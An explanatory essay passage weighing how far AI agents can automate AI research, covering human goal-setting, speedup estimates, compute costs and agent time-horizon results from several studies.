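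Sceptics can point out that people still set the goals and the standards. People chose the benchmarks and rules in PostTrainBench, and prediction error as the measure for the trained proposer. OpenAI says that "people still set our research priorities". The usual reply is that the human share is shrinking. The best figure supporting this is Anthropic's rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, if the ratings are sound. The proposer experiment also suggests that models can learn part of what researchers call judgement, though only when the score is already fixed.

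How much human work slows the loop depends more on how long it takes than on how important it is. A person can set a goal in an afternoon that keeps agents busy for weeks. If human decisions took up 5 per cent of the original working time and everything else became instant, work would go 20 times as fast, with people still in charge of every goal. The sceptics' case is stronger where checking takes a long time and can't be handed over. For example, the authors in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to read the agents' results to find out that they weren't good enough.

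Each small training run still takes 45 chip-hours, however good the agent is, and results from small models don't always carry over to large ones. Giving agents more time doesn't always help. In Rank and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving its models after about five of its ten hours, and agents given 20 hours often stopped before the tenth.
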